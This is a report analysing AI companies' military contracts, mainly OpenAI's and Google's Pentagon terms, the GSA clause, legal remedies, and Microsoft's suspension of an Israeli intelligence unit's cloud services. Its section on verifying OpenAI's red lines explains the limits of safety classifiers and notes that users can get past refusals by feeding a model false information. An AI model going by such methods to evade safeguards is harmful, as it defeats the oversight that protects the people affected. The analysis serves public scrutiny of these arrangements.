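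The natural reading may not prevail, however. *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) focuses on the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". The government generally treats Americans' records in its foreign intelligence data as incidental, even when it knows in advance that they will be there. Laperruque's example is US Special Operations Command, which bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If one per cent of them were American, the military obtained location data on nearly a million Americans, arguably without deliberately tracking any.

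Laperruque also notes that the government has long used "surveillance" to mean collecting data, not searching data it already holds. The March clause does mention the "use" of purchased data, which counts against that argument, but the laws it cites don't generally define "tracking" or "monitoring". The clause begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which a government lawyer could take to mean that it bans only what those laws already ban. It also covers only US persons, and according to an expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026), neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's terms prohibit mass surveillance of foreigners.

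Laperruque wondered why the department accepted from OpenAI the restrictions it had just rejected from Anthropic. They were probably not the same restrictions. In an internal memo, Amodei wrote that near the end of the talks the Pentagon offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, described the same disagreement in hostile terms. He wrote that Anthropic wanted to stop the department from using any public database, according to Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage*. A ban on analysing bulk data applies regardless of intent, while OpenAI's clause depends on what the analysts intended, which usually only the department knows.

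The exclusion of intelligence agencies is easier to enforce, because OpenAI can check who holds an account without judging anyone's purpose. OpenAI says the department "affirmed" that agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would not use the service, but it did not publish a clause to that effect. Altman said such use would need "a follow-on modification" to the contract, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

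Laperruque considers the exclusion meaningful because these agencies buy a lot of data. But he asks what happens when their staff join a task force with other units, or ask another part of the department to run a search for them. Military commands also have their own intelligence staff. US Cyber Command, which has long shared a commander with the NSA, is a combatant command, not an intelligence agency. Poulson, who reports on military AI contracts, has written about a separate OpenAI contract with Cyber Command. He points out that the government's public spending database omits many of the Pentagon's AI awards because of their legal form.

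### Whether OpenAI can verify its red lines

OpenAI claims that its set-up "will enable us to independently verify that these red lines are not crossed", but much of it did not exist when the company wrote this. Fortune described the technical systems as something OpenAI planned to build. A few days later Connie LaRossa, who leads the company's US national security policy, said that the terms of the safeguards were "still being negotiated", with three months set aside for implementation.

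The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that Amodei, in his memo to employees, called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". But in the fuller version in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*, he put such measures, in military use, at "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater". He argued that a model cannot determine whether a human will review its answer, whether the people in a file are Americans, or whether they consented to the use of their data. He also argued that a user can often get past a refusal simply by giving the model false information about the data. Amodei was writing about a rival that had just won the work his company lost, but his point about what information reaches the model applies equally to a classifier reading the same text.

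For the red lines on weapons and automated decisions, the classifier could provide only limited evidence of human review. The logs might show a weapons program sending requests faster than any officer could read the answers, which would be good evidence that nobody is reviewing them. But if the answers appear on an officer's screen, the logs cannot show whether the officer thought about them before ordering a strike. Transformer reports that an anonymous source with knowledge of the negotiations made the same point to The Verge. Similarly, when a model scores a thousand people, its output does not show whether an official will reconsider the scores.

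A classifier checking for surveillance can recognise a large file of phone locations, but often cannot tell whose phones they are or why the analyst wants them. OpenAI's cleared staff can ask, but the answer comes from the unit they are checking. OpenAI can therefore discover some violations by itself, particularly careless ones, but it cannot confirm that there are none, so "independently verify" is too strong a description.

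It is also unclear what OpenAI may do once it has found something. The company says it has "full discretion" over the safety stack, while the contract lets the department use the system for all lawful purposes. If a filter blocks a search that the department considers lawful, the published clauses don't settle which provision takes priority. The Verge's source said the classifiers would not be allowed to stop an action that the government had judged legal. Altman also reportedly told his staff in March that the company does not "get to make operational decisions".

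OpenAI also has reason to use whatever discretion it has cautiously. In September the D.C. Circuit counted Claude's refusals among the grounds for excluding Anthropic from defence work. A filter that blocks lawful military requests could put OpenAI at risk of exclusion too.

OpenAI told its critics that the alternative was worse, saying that other AI companies had reduced or removed their safeguards for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. The California court's findings about Claude Gov later supported this claim. Even a filter that catches only careless users may discourage others and leave a record for a later investigation. Amodei estimated that such measures are 20 percent real, and Anthropic had none that it could use on the Pentagon's network. OpenAI's weakness is that its filters check for breaches of terms that forbid less than Anthropic's did.

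It also matters who runs the filter. Amodei wrote that Palantir, the defence software company through which Anthropic served US agencies, had offered Anthropic and OpenAI a classifier to block certain uses. He thought Palantir meant it mainly to placate unhappy employees. If a defence contractor ran the filter, the AI vendor would be relying on a company that depends on the Pentagon for business. The Decoder reports that OpenAI does not work with Palantir on its Pentagon contract, and OpenAI says it runs its own filter.

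### Whether cloud-only deployment rules out autonomous weapons

OpenAI's argument about weapons depends more on where the model runs than on filters. A fully autonomous weapon has to keep working when the enemy jams its connection, so the model that controls it must be on board. OpenAI does not put its models on such devices, so it concludes that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons.

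This does rule out one important use, and it keeps the weights off equipment in the field, where OpenAI would have no filters or staff. The Intercept cites a New York Times report from August 2026 on an example of that use, fully autonomous drones guided by software running on Nvidia chips.

But controlling the weapon in its last seconds of flight is only the end of a longer process, which soldiers call the kill chain. Before that, people or software must find, identify and rank possible targets and assign a weapon to each. A model in a data centre can do all of this before launch and send the result to a drone that needs only enough software to reach the target and recognise it. Transformer reports that drones of the kind used in Ukraine often work in roughly this way, with a small vision model on a cheap on-board computer and everything else in the cloud. According to The Atlantic, Anthropic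 rejected the cloud-only solution because battlefield networks increasingly connect drones to cloud data centres.

The military already uses large language models on classified networks for targeting. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Anthropic's models in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification". Amodei told Bloomberg News that he did not know whether Claude had played a part in a strike there that killed 120 schoolchildren. OpenAI's arrangement has an advantage, because a cleared engineer with access to the logs might be able to tell whether an OpenAI model had played a part in a strike, though only afterward.

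In a Pentagon drone-swarm contest with a $100 million prize, a team led by Applied Intuition planned to use OpenAI's models to turn spoken commands into digital instructions for the drones, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's*. The contest is separate from the classified contract, but the same design could run on a classified cloud. The model would arguably help to direct autonomous weapons, which the red line forbids, but the contract leaves room for this because its clause forbids only directing them "independently".

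A human may also approve targets without really judging them. Laperruque mentions Lavender, an Israeli system whose operators spent less than a minute on each target it generated. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, an interview with Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote Directive 3000.09, concludes that generals who trust their dashboards too much are a greater danger than killer drones. A cloud-only rule doesn't prevent this, since the dashboard may well run in the cloud.

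### The arrangement since March

OpenAI's other work for the department shows how slowly software can reach military networks. *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 9 February, announced a version of ChatGPT for a platform used by three million military and civilian personnel. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported that this version went live for unclassified work on 31 August, after months of security testing. If new classifiers on the classified cloud need similar testing, OpenAI's filters could lag well behind the methods people use to get round them.

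OpenAI had also asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company. On 1 May the Pentagon announced further deals for its classified networks with companies including Nvidia, Google and SpaceX, according to *Pentagon Reaches AI Deals For Classified Network Use* (Setty, 2026).

The most serious dispute since March concerns the model itself. In September, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) published a contract document in which the department sought a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said that this was an early draft, that it had rejected the wording and that the signed agreement does not contain it. The Pentagon also called the document a draft. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing on the document marked it as a draft. The government's lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version,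 then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. A separate paper shows that OpenAI agreed to some version of the same amendment on 6 February, three weeks before the classified deal.

OpenAI's denial is specific and may well be true, but the document shows that the department tried to get a more compliant model by contract. Agreeing to this would not necessarily break OpenAI's promise not to supply models without safety training, because a model can have safety training and still refuse very little. If the department got such a model, OpenAI would depend more on its classifiers, since the model itself would refuse fewer requests.

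OpenAI told The Intercept in September that the signed agreement contains all three red lines. As of early December 2026, there was no publicly known case of OpenAI's filters blocking a military request on the classified network, or of its staff reporting a violation. The department may have kept to the terms, the filters may have missed breaches, or any incident may be secret.

OpenAI has also extended its military work to NATO. In a November exercise, NATO operators built and deployed AI agents with the company's help, according to *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026). The surveillance clauses that OpenAI negotiated with the Pentagon protect only US persons. If OpenAI reused them for NATO, they would not protect the citizens of other member countries.

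## Google and the "any lawful use" clause: what a vendor can do when the US government breaks the terms

OpenAI says its agreement with the Pentagon lets it control its own filters. Google made a similar deal two months later but, according to press reports, must change its filters when the government asks. Both companies negotiated under a policy that Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, had set for every AI supplier in January 2026. A vendor that accepts this policy and later objects to a use must rely on legal remedies, which are weaker against the US government than against a private customer.

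### The January 2026 memorandum

In a memorandum to senior leaders on 9 January, Hegseth gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services (Department of War, 2026). He also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

Under an "any lawful use" clause, the law is the only limit on what the Pentagon may do with a model. LexBlog summarised the department's position as allowing no usage limits beyond those in statute. The department's directive on autonomous weapons is policy, not statute, so using a weapon that violates it might still count as lawful. In practice the department's own lawyers decide what is lawful, often in opinions that the public never sees.

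Other parts of the memorandum make it harder for a vendor to influence how the military uses its model. Vendors must be able to deliver their latest models within 30 days of public release. A board that meets monthly may waive non-statutory requirements, and the memorandum lists testing and certification among the possible obstacles to remove. Hegseth reasoned that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Yet the California court relied on the department's testing of each new version when it rejected the claim that Anthropic might tamper with a future model. The memorandum also requires systems whose components the department can quickly swap, which would let it replace a vendor that withheld its next model.

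The memorandum also rules out models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. An official could call a model's refusal to help with surveillance ideological, even though a refusal is not a false answer. In October the Pentagon's contracting policy office sent buyers guidance on the president's demands for "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

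### The civilian clause that lost its "any lawful purpose" licence

The General Services Administration (GSA) proposed a similar rule on 6 March, a week after the government cut ties with Anthropic. GSA negotiates contracts that other federal agencies buy through. Its draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" while the contract lasted.

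The draft also said that an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of its vendor's discretionary policies, but it would not have required vendors to retrain the model or change its weights. A vendor would therefore have had to switch off a filter that enforced its usage policy, but could have kept a refusal trained into the model to enforce the same policy.

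The draft allowed human review of government data only where strictly necessary to run the service or respond to incidents, which would have left a vendor's staff little room to investigate misuse. According to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026), it would also have overridden terms of sale that the government had previously accepted. Americans for Responsible Innovation expressed "grave concerns" in its *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026), partly about the irrevocable licence.

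GSA withdrew the licence after industry objected. Its June redraft limited the government to the purposes and scope of work in each contract (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). Under it, an agency that bought a model to summarise benefit claims could not use that purchase to search for people to deport. The final version took effect on 19 October, and *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports no return of the broad licence.

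The final clause still overrides any conflicting vendor policy, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. The clause also defines "government usage context" as records that show how the government works or what it is privately doing. The March draft treated such records as government data that the vendor could use only to perform the contract. A vendor would need the same records to look for misuse.

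### Google's agreement for Gemini

In 2018 Google employees wrote a letter asking the company to leave Project Maven, a military programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) quotes their belief that Google "should not be in the business of war". Google let its Maven contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. It dropped those bans in 2025.

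On 28 April 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Hours earlier, more than 560 employees had published a letter of protest, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. The full contract is classified, so the public knows the terms mainly from an anonymous source, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*. Reuters, in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post, said it could not verify the report, but Google described the deal as an amendment to its existing contract. A source also confirmed the "all lawful use" wording to Axios (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026).

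Under the contract, Gemini reportedly "should not" be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and ...". Google gets no right "to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". 9to5Google also quotes a requirement that Google help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request.

The first of these provisions is weak for two reasons. Contracts usually express a binding ban with "may not" or "shall not", while "should not" sounds more like a shared hope. The phrase about human oversight could also apply to surveillance, not just weapons, in which case a mass surveillance programme supervised by an officer would comply. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who said he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, called the terms "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". If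 the reported wording is accurate, his description is fair. Google could still object to an unlawful use, because the clause denies it a veto only over lawful decisions, but it would have to persuade a court that the government had broken the law.

The duty to adjust filters matters more in daily use. Google's engineers may still configure the filters, but the government can order changes to this technical control. The reported wording covers settings and filters and does not mention the model's training, so Gemini might still refuse some requests.

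Google had more influence over what it built. Tom's Hardware reports that Google left the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest after an internal ethics review. The classified agreement that allows "any lawful government purpose" doesn't oblige Google to enter a contest, so a vendor can still decline to develop a particular weapon, even if it can't stop the military from using a general model to help run one.

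### What the other suppliers accepted

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to similar terms by May. The details differ, and the government has not published the classified contracts of most of these companies.

| Supplier | Uses allowed | Stated limits | Who controls the filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the break | Those its military usage policy permitted | No mass surveillance of Americans; no lethal autonomous warfare | Customer's side |
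| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | Clauses on surveillance, weapons and automated decisions | OpenAI, by its own account |
| Google, as reported | Any lawful government purpose | "Should not" be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without human oversight | Google, adjusting them at the government's request |
| xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia | Similar, according to Fortune | None made public | Not public |

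Microsoft and Amazon also host other companies' models on their cloud services. If a model vendor's policy were stricter than the terms its cloud operator had agreed with the Pentagon, the vendor would depend on an operator that had already promised not to restrict lawful uses.

### Which vendor terms survive in a federal contract

US procurement rules have long required agencies to buy commercial software under the licence the vendor offers the public, if that licence is consistent with federal law and meets the agency's needs. Federal law overrides some ordinary licence terms. For example, an agency generally cannot promise to cover a vendor's future losses without limit, because the Anti-Deficiency Act bars officials from committing money that Congress has not provided.

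GSA's standard terms for commercial software have also barred a vendor from suspending an agency's rights when it believes the agency has broken the licence, unless the contract allows suspension. The vendor must keep performing while it pursues a claim. An agency that bought Claude on these terms could break Anthropic's rules and keep its access until the dispute ended.

Federal law does not prevent an agency from accepting a ban on surveillance, as the Pentagon's use of Claude under Anthropic's policy showed. The January memorandum is based instead on the agency's needs. Once the department says it needs every lawful use, any vendor policy that forbids a lawful use does not meet that need.

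The Pentagon also buys AI prototypes through agreements called "other transactions", as it did with OpenAI in 2025. Most procurement rules do not apply to these agreements, so the parties can write their own terms for disputes and suspension. A vendor with enough bargaining power could negotiate the right to switch off its service, but Google reportedly accepted a clause that denies it a veto.

### What a vendor can win in court

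Under an ordinary procurement contract, a vendor first sends a written claim to the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract for the agency accused of breaking it. If the officer rejects the claim, the vendor can appeal to a board of contract appeals or sue in the US Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the government. A vendor that sold through a contractor, as Anthropic did, usually needs that contractor to bring the claim for it.

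These tribunals can award damages and, in some disputes, declare what a clause means. A declaration would help a vendor whose contract really forbade a use, because government lawyers would find the declaration hard to ignore. The tribunals generally cannot order a military unit to stop using a model.

Damages are also a poor remedy when a customer uses a model for a forbidden purpose. A court tries to put the vendor in the position it would have been in if the customer had kept the contract. If a department uses a model to track Americans, the vendor has probably lost no sales and may have earned more in usage fees. It could argue that the scandal drove away other customers, but it would have to prove that link and put a figure on the loss. The people the department tracked are not parties to the contract and would have to bring their own cases.

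A vendor could also sue for copyright infringement. A court can issue an injunction ordering a private company to stop copying software without permission. When the US government infringes a copyright, however, a federal statute, 28 U.S.C. 1498, allows the owner only to sue the government for money in the Court of Federal Claims. The statute also protects contractors acting with the government's authorisation, so the vendor could not get an injunction against the cloud company running the classified network either.

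The vendor would also have to show that the misuse infringed its copyright. US courts distinguish a condition of a licence, which the customer must meet to have the right to copy the software, from a promise about how the customer will behave. Breaking a promise normally gives the vendor only a contract claim. Whether copyright protects model weights is also unsettled, since an automated training process sets them. An agency that sends requests to a model in the vendor's cloud makes no copy of the weights, so the statute would mainly help vendors that had delivered a copy.

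A case about ordinary software shows how little a vendor may receive even when it wins. The US Navy copied a German company's 3D graphics program onto hundreds of thousands of computers without running the tracking software that was supposed to count users. In *Bitmanagement Software v. United States*, the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in such cases, held in 2021 that this was infringement. Bitmanagement sought tens of millions of dollars. The Court of Federal Claims awarded $154,400, based on what the Navy would have paid for the few hundred people who actually used the program, and the Federal Circuit upheld that sum in 2025. A vendor that objected only to the purpose for which the government used a properly licensed copy would not have unpaid copies, as Bitmanagement did, on which to base damages.

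Built-in expiry dates do not solve the problem either. *Blueport v. United States* (2008) concerned a program that an Air Force sergeant had written in his spare time and set to expire. When the Air Force could not agree terms with the company that owned the rights, a contractor altered the code to keep the program running. The company sued under the law against breaking software locks, but the Federal Circuit held that Congress had not allowed such suits against the federal government. The company's copyright claim also failed, because the sergeant was a government employee who had been in a position to encourage his colleagues to use the program. An outside AI vendor would avoid the obstacle to the copyright claim, but it still could not sue the government for breaking a software lock.

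### How secrecy weakens each remedy

If a defence analyst used Gemini on a classified network to match the phone records of thousands of Americans, and Google's contract clearly forbade this, Google would have to find out before it could respond. Unless it could read the requests, it would depend on someone on the customer's side to report them.

A security-cleared Google engineer who noticed the work could not tell managers or lawyers who lack clearance or a need to know, because sharing secret information with them is a crime. The engineer could report the work to the department's inspector general or to Congress. Either might stop the programme, but they would not be enforcing Google's rights.

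Time limits on claims also favour the government. A copyright owner cannot recover for infringement that took place more than three years before it sued, so a secret programme could end and become too old to sue over before the vendor learned of it. The limit for contract claims is six years, and it normally runs from when the vendor knew or should have known of the breach.

A vendor that learned of the breach in time would still need evidence it could use in court. Federal courts can hear some classified evidence through cleared lawyers, but the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), two companies building a stealth aircraft argued that the Pentagon had caused their delays by not sharing what it knew about stealth technology. The Supreme Court held that courts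 could not decide that question without exposing secrets, and left both sides where they were when the suit was filed. The same outcome in a dispute over a model would favor the department, which would already have the model and the results of the surveillance.

A vendor can refuse to supply the next model or renew the contract without proving a breach, so refusal may be its most useful remedy. Toh and Mullins (2026) report in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that the Pentagon was still struggling to remove Claude from its most important systems months after banning it. That difficulty gives a vendor some leverage, though the department's push for replaceable components would reduce it. Refusing also carries a risk, since the D.C. Circuit has upheld Anthropic's exclusion after the company refused a contract term.

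### Who should set the limits

Toh and Mullins report that Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, argued that the military's rules and policies cannot be left to one company. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither the public nor the soldiers who depend on a model can vote out its vendor. If each supplier kept its own list of forbidden uses, a commander whose system combined several suppliers' models would have to follow several sets of rules. Vendors can also change their rules. Google dropped its ban on weapons work after seven years, and employees who had relied on the ban had no way to keep it.

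This is a strong argument against letting a company approve or block individual operations. It is weaker against a term that both sides negotiate before the sale, because the government can reject the term and buy elsewhere. The January memorandum goes beyond denying companies a veto, since it requires the same clause in every contract for AI services. A Pentagon office willing to promise not to use a model on Americans' data would need an exception to make that promise.

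The argument also depends on the law containing the limits that elected officials want. Axios reported in April that Congress had stalled on military AI, and that contracts could still have loopholes without new legislation. When Congress has not ruled on a practice, such as analyzing purchased data, "any lawful use" leaves the decision to the president's officials and their lawyers. That is more democratic than letting Google decide, but much less democratic than a vote in Congress.

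The Pentagon's own agreements give some support to Anthropic's argument that a vendor knows where its model is unreliable. The Intercept found that the 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI required the companies to provide "risk forecasting" about their models because the companies could help the department avoid surprises. Vendors see failures across millions of users, while the department sees its own tests and operations. But vendors also have a financial interest in how people see those risks. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that independent assessment would serve the public better than the companies' word.

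A vendor's technical knowledge justifies a duty to warn the military, and perhaps an independent test before a model helps choose targets. It doesn't justify giving the vendor the final decision, because the department can act on a warning without giving up control. But officials may ignore warnings, since Hegseth's memorandum instructs them to treat delay as the greater danger.

Reliability also matters less to the dispute over surveillance. A more reliable model would weaken some objections to autonomous weapons, but it would make watching a whole population cheaper and more accurate. Congress could ban the bulk analysis of purchased data about Americans. "Any lawful use" would then exclude it for every supplier, including those that never asked for a limit. But a vendor that cannot see the classified network still could not tell whether the department was obeying the ban.

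## Microsoft, Google and Amazon in Israel: cutting off a government cloud customer, or signing away the right to

No AI company is publicly known to have cut off the Pentagon's access because the department broke a use restriction, but Microsoft did something similar to an Israeli military intelligence unit. On 25 September 2025 it disabled cloud storage and AI services for the unit, after journalists reported that the unit kept recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Google and Amazon also sell cloud services to the Israeli government, under a 2021 contract called Project Nimbus, in which they reportedly promised never to cut off service in this way.

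In both cases the companies own the data centres, so they have the physical means to cut off a customer. Whether they can do so in practice depends on what they know about the customer's activities and on the contracts they have signed.

### How Microsoft came to suspend the unit

In early 2025 Microsoft's employees and the public raised concerns about press reports that the Israeli military was using Azure, the company's cloud service, and its AI tools in the Gaza war. Microsoft conducted an internal review, hired an outside firm to find more facts, interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms.

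In the same statement, Microsoft acknowledged that it does not see "how customers use our software on their own servers or other devices" and could not see the ministry's government cloud, which other providers run. According to Fortune, Microsoft did not answer when asked whether it or the outside firm had consulted the Israeli military. The May finding was therefore weak evidence that the ministry had kept to the terms. It showed mainly that Microsoft's own staff and files had not revealed a breach.

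On 6 August the Guardian, working with the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's equivalent of the US National Security Agency, was using Azure to store phone calls it had intercepted from Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The unit kept most of them in a data centre in the Netherlands. Access Now, a digital rights group, puts the Israeli military's total data on Azure at more than 11,500 terabytes by July 2025. The Guardian later estimated that the calls made up as much as 8,000 terabytes of that. Sources in the unit alleged that it had used the recordings to choose bombing targets in Gaza, and to blackmail or detain people in the West Bank.

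Microsoft responded nine days later by hiring the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review, and said its standard terms prohibit this kind of use. In May it had described the same terms more loosely, as a ban on inflicting harm or affecting people in ways the law prohibits. By June 2026 it was listing the mass surveillance of civilians as an example of a forbidden use. A vendor that writes its own terms can adjust its interpretation of them as it learns more. This helps it respond to unforeseen abuses but makes the rules less predictable for customers.

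Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees on 25 September, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's account. The evidence included the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had told the ministry that it was disabling certain subscriptions, including specific storage and AI services.

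The ministry then had a chance to show that its use of those services complied with the terms, according to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026. Microsoft did not announce in that report that it had restored the services. This order favoured Microsoft, because the services stayed off while the ministry made its case. Under the General Services Administration's standard software terms in the US, by contrast, a vendor must usually keep performing while it pursues a claim against an agency.

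Microsoft's public terms for online services allow it to suspend a customer that breaks the acceptable use policy, but only to the extent reasonably necessary. That limit probably explains why Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions and not the whole account.

### What billing and usage records can show

Cloud companies charge by use, so they have to measure it. They record how many gigabytes each subscription stores and where, how many hours of audio a speech service transcribes, and how many characters a translation service handles. A customer can encrypt its stored files with its own keys, but the company will still know how much space they take up.

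Suppose a military account holds 8,000 terabytes in the Netherlands. At a typical list price of about two cents per gigabyte a month, storage would cost around $160,000 a month, too little to stand out in a defence ministry's bill. The files might be drone video, backups or scanned paperwork. If the same account pays to transcribe several million hours of speech, the company can reasonably conclude that many of the files are recordings of people talking. It still cannot tell from the bill whether those people are suspects, soldiers or everyone in Gaza who owns a phone.

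The Guardian's story supplied much of the missing information. It named the unit, the country where the data was stored and the type of file. Microsoft's investigators could check each detail against the company's records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and chat messages. These records were good enough to confirm an accusation, but much of the material must already have existed in May, when Microsoft announced that it had found nothing.

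Emails may have been as useful as the billing records. The Guardian reported that Microsoft engineers had worked with Unit 8200 on a separate, specially secured area within Azure. A project like that produces sales plans and technical discussions, which can describe a customer's purpose when usage data cannot.

Neither Microsoft nor Covington opened the ministry's files. Smith said that Microsoft does not access customers' content in this type of investigation, because customers need to trust the service. The same promise protects newspapers, hospitals and human rights groups that use Azure. If Microsoft had searched an intelligence agency's files because of a press report, other governments could have cited that precedent when asking it to search a newspaper's files.

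Because of the promise, Microsoft relied on other people to discover the surveillance. Smith thanked the Guardian for its reporting, and said that some of the newspaper's sources were outside Microsoft and "had information we could not access". The Decoder criticised the company's final report because nobody had examined what the military data contained. That is a fair criticism of the report as an account of what happened to Palestinians, but it does less to undermine the suspension, since Microsoft was applying its own terms and did not have to prove its case in court first.

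A cloud company could learn more without reading any files. Before signing a contract, it could ask a military customer to declare what it planned to store and roughly how much, then later compare the declaration with metered usage. If a unit that had declared 500 terabytes of office documents was storing 8,000 terabytes and paying for mass transcription, the company would have a reason to ask questions before journalists did. The customer could lie, but its declaration would have to match its billed usage to avoid raising suspicion.

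### What the suspension stopped

Microsoft cut off particular services to one unit, but it still supplies the Israeli defence ministry with software, professional services, cloud storage and AI, including translation, and still helps to defend Israel's networks against cyberattacks. The suspension's effectiveness therefore depends partly on whether Microsoft can recognise the same work if another unit does it. If analysts moved intercepted calls to a different unit's subscription, Microsoft might notice a sudden jump in storage, but it would again not know what the files were.

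Unit 8200 had probably already moved most of the recordings. It appeared to have taken the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August story, according to extracts of the Guardian's reporting republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Intelligence sources said that the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to the Guardian's request for comment, and Microsoft's 2026 report attributes the plan only to press reports. It is not publicly established that the recordings reached Amazon.

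The size of the archive makes a quick move difficult, though not impossible. Sending 8,000 terabytes would take about 74 days over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, or a little over a week at 100 gigabits per second. A military intelligence service could afford the faster connection, and it had seven weeks between the Guardian's story and the suspension. Microsoft had announced its second review in August, so the unit knew it might lose access.

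A criminal case in the United States suggests that the unit did not save everything. Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a man from Gaza, is accused of taking part in the attacks of 7 October 2023, and prosecutors have six recordings of his calls. According to a document from the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, which was filed in the case and described in The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* (2026), Israeli authorities have been unable to reach the original recordings since September 2025 because Microsoft blocked the cloud service that held them. Al-Muhtadi has asked the court to stop the authentication of the prosecutors' copies, and by mid-October 2026 no ruling had been reported.

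This account seems to conflict with earlier reports that Unit 8200 had expected the suspension and made extra backups. Both could be true if the unit copied only the material it valued most, or if the Shin Bet cannot use the unit's backups. If the outlet described the filing correctly, it is the best public evidence that the suspension denied Israeli agencies something they wanted. It also shows that a narrow suspension can have wide effects, since Microsoft acted against a military unit over mass surveillance and a different agency lost access to evidence about a suspect in a mass killing.

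The suspension could not undo what the unit had already done with the recordings. The Guardian reported that the system had been running since 2022, so the unit had already had about three years to use it. Microsoft took away a convenient place to keep the archive and tools for processing it, but Israel had other suppliers for both.

### What Microsoft changed in 2026

As a result of the inquiry, the general manager of Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary, Alon Haimovich, left, as did senior staff in its governance department, and Microsoft placed the subsidiary under its French management, according to *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026) by the Institute for Human Rights and Business. The institute noted that outside journalism and the legal review that followed had prompted Microsoft to act, not criticism from its own staff. The EFF, a US digital rights group, cited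 reports that Microsoft had fired Haimovich. Microsoft's final report does not mention the departures.

That report lists five areas for improvement. Microsoft will strengthen its reviews before signing national security contracts and revisit its policies when a project's scope changes. It will give employees clearer guidance, and it has opened a channel for reporting concerns anonymously. These steps are meant to help Microsoft learn more from its own staff and from what customers say before they buy, but none of them lets it inspect a customer's content.

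*Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) also covers the remaining area, employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments. Like a cleared Google engineer on the Pentagon's networks, a Microsoft engineer with an Israeli clearance may know what a military project is for but be unable to tell the company's lawyers. Microsoft says it will keep obeying clearance laws everywhere, so clearer guidance can reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

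European law offers a separate route, because the recordings of the calls were stored in the Netherlands and Microsoft's European headquarters are in Ireland. EU data protection law covers companies established in the EU even when the people whose data they process live elsewhere. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties has complained to Ireland's data protection regulator, alleging that Microsoft's processing of the calls facilitated war crimes and that the company obscured evidence of illegal processing, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The regulator can demand records regardless of what Microsoft has promised its customer. But if the recordings have left the EU, it may have to work largely from the same bills and emails that Microsoft used.

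### The no-suspension terms of Project Nimbus

The Israeli government chose Google and Amazon over Microsoft, Oracle and IBM for Nimbus in April 2021, and signed the contract the next month. Israel Hayom's *Israel signs $1B deal with Amazon, Google cloud services for public sector* (2021) reported that the contract covered the public sector and the military. It is worth about $1.2 billion and runs for an initial seven years.

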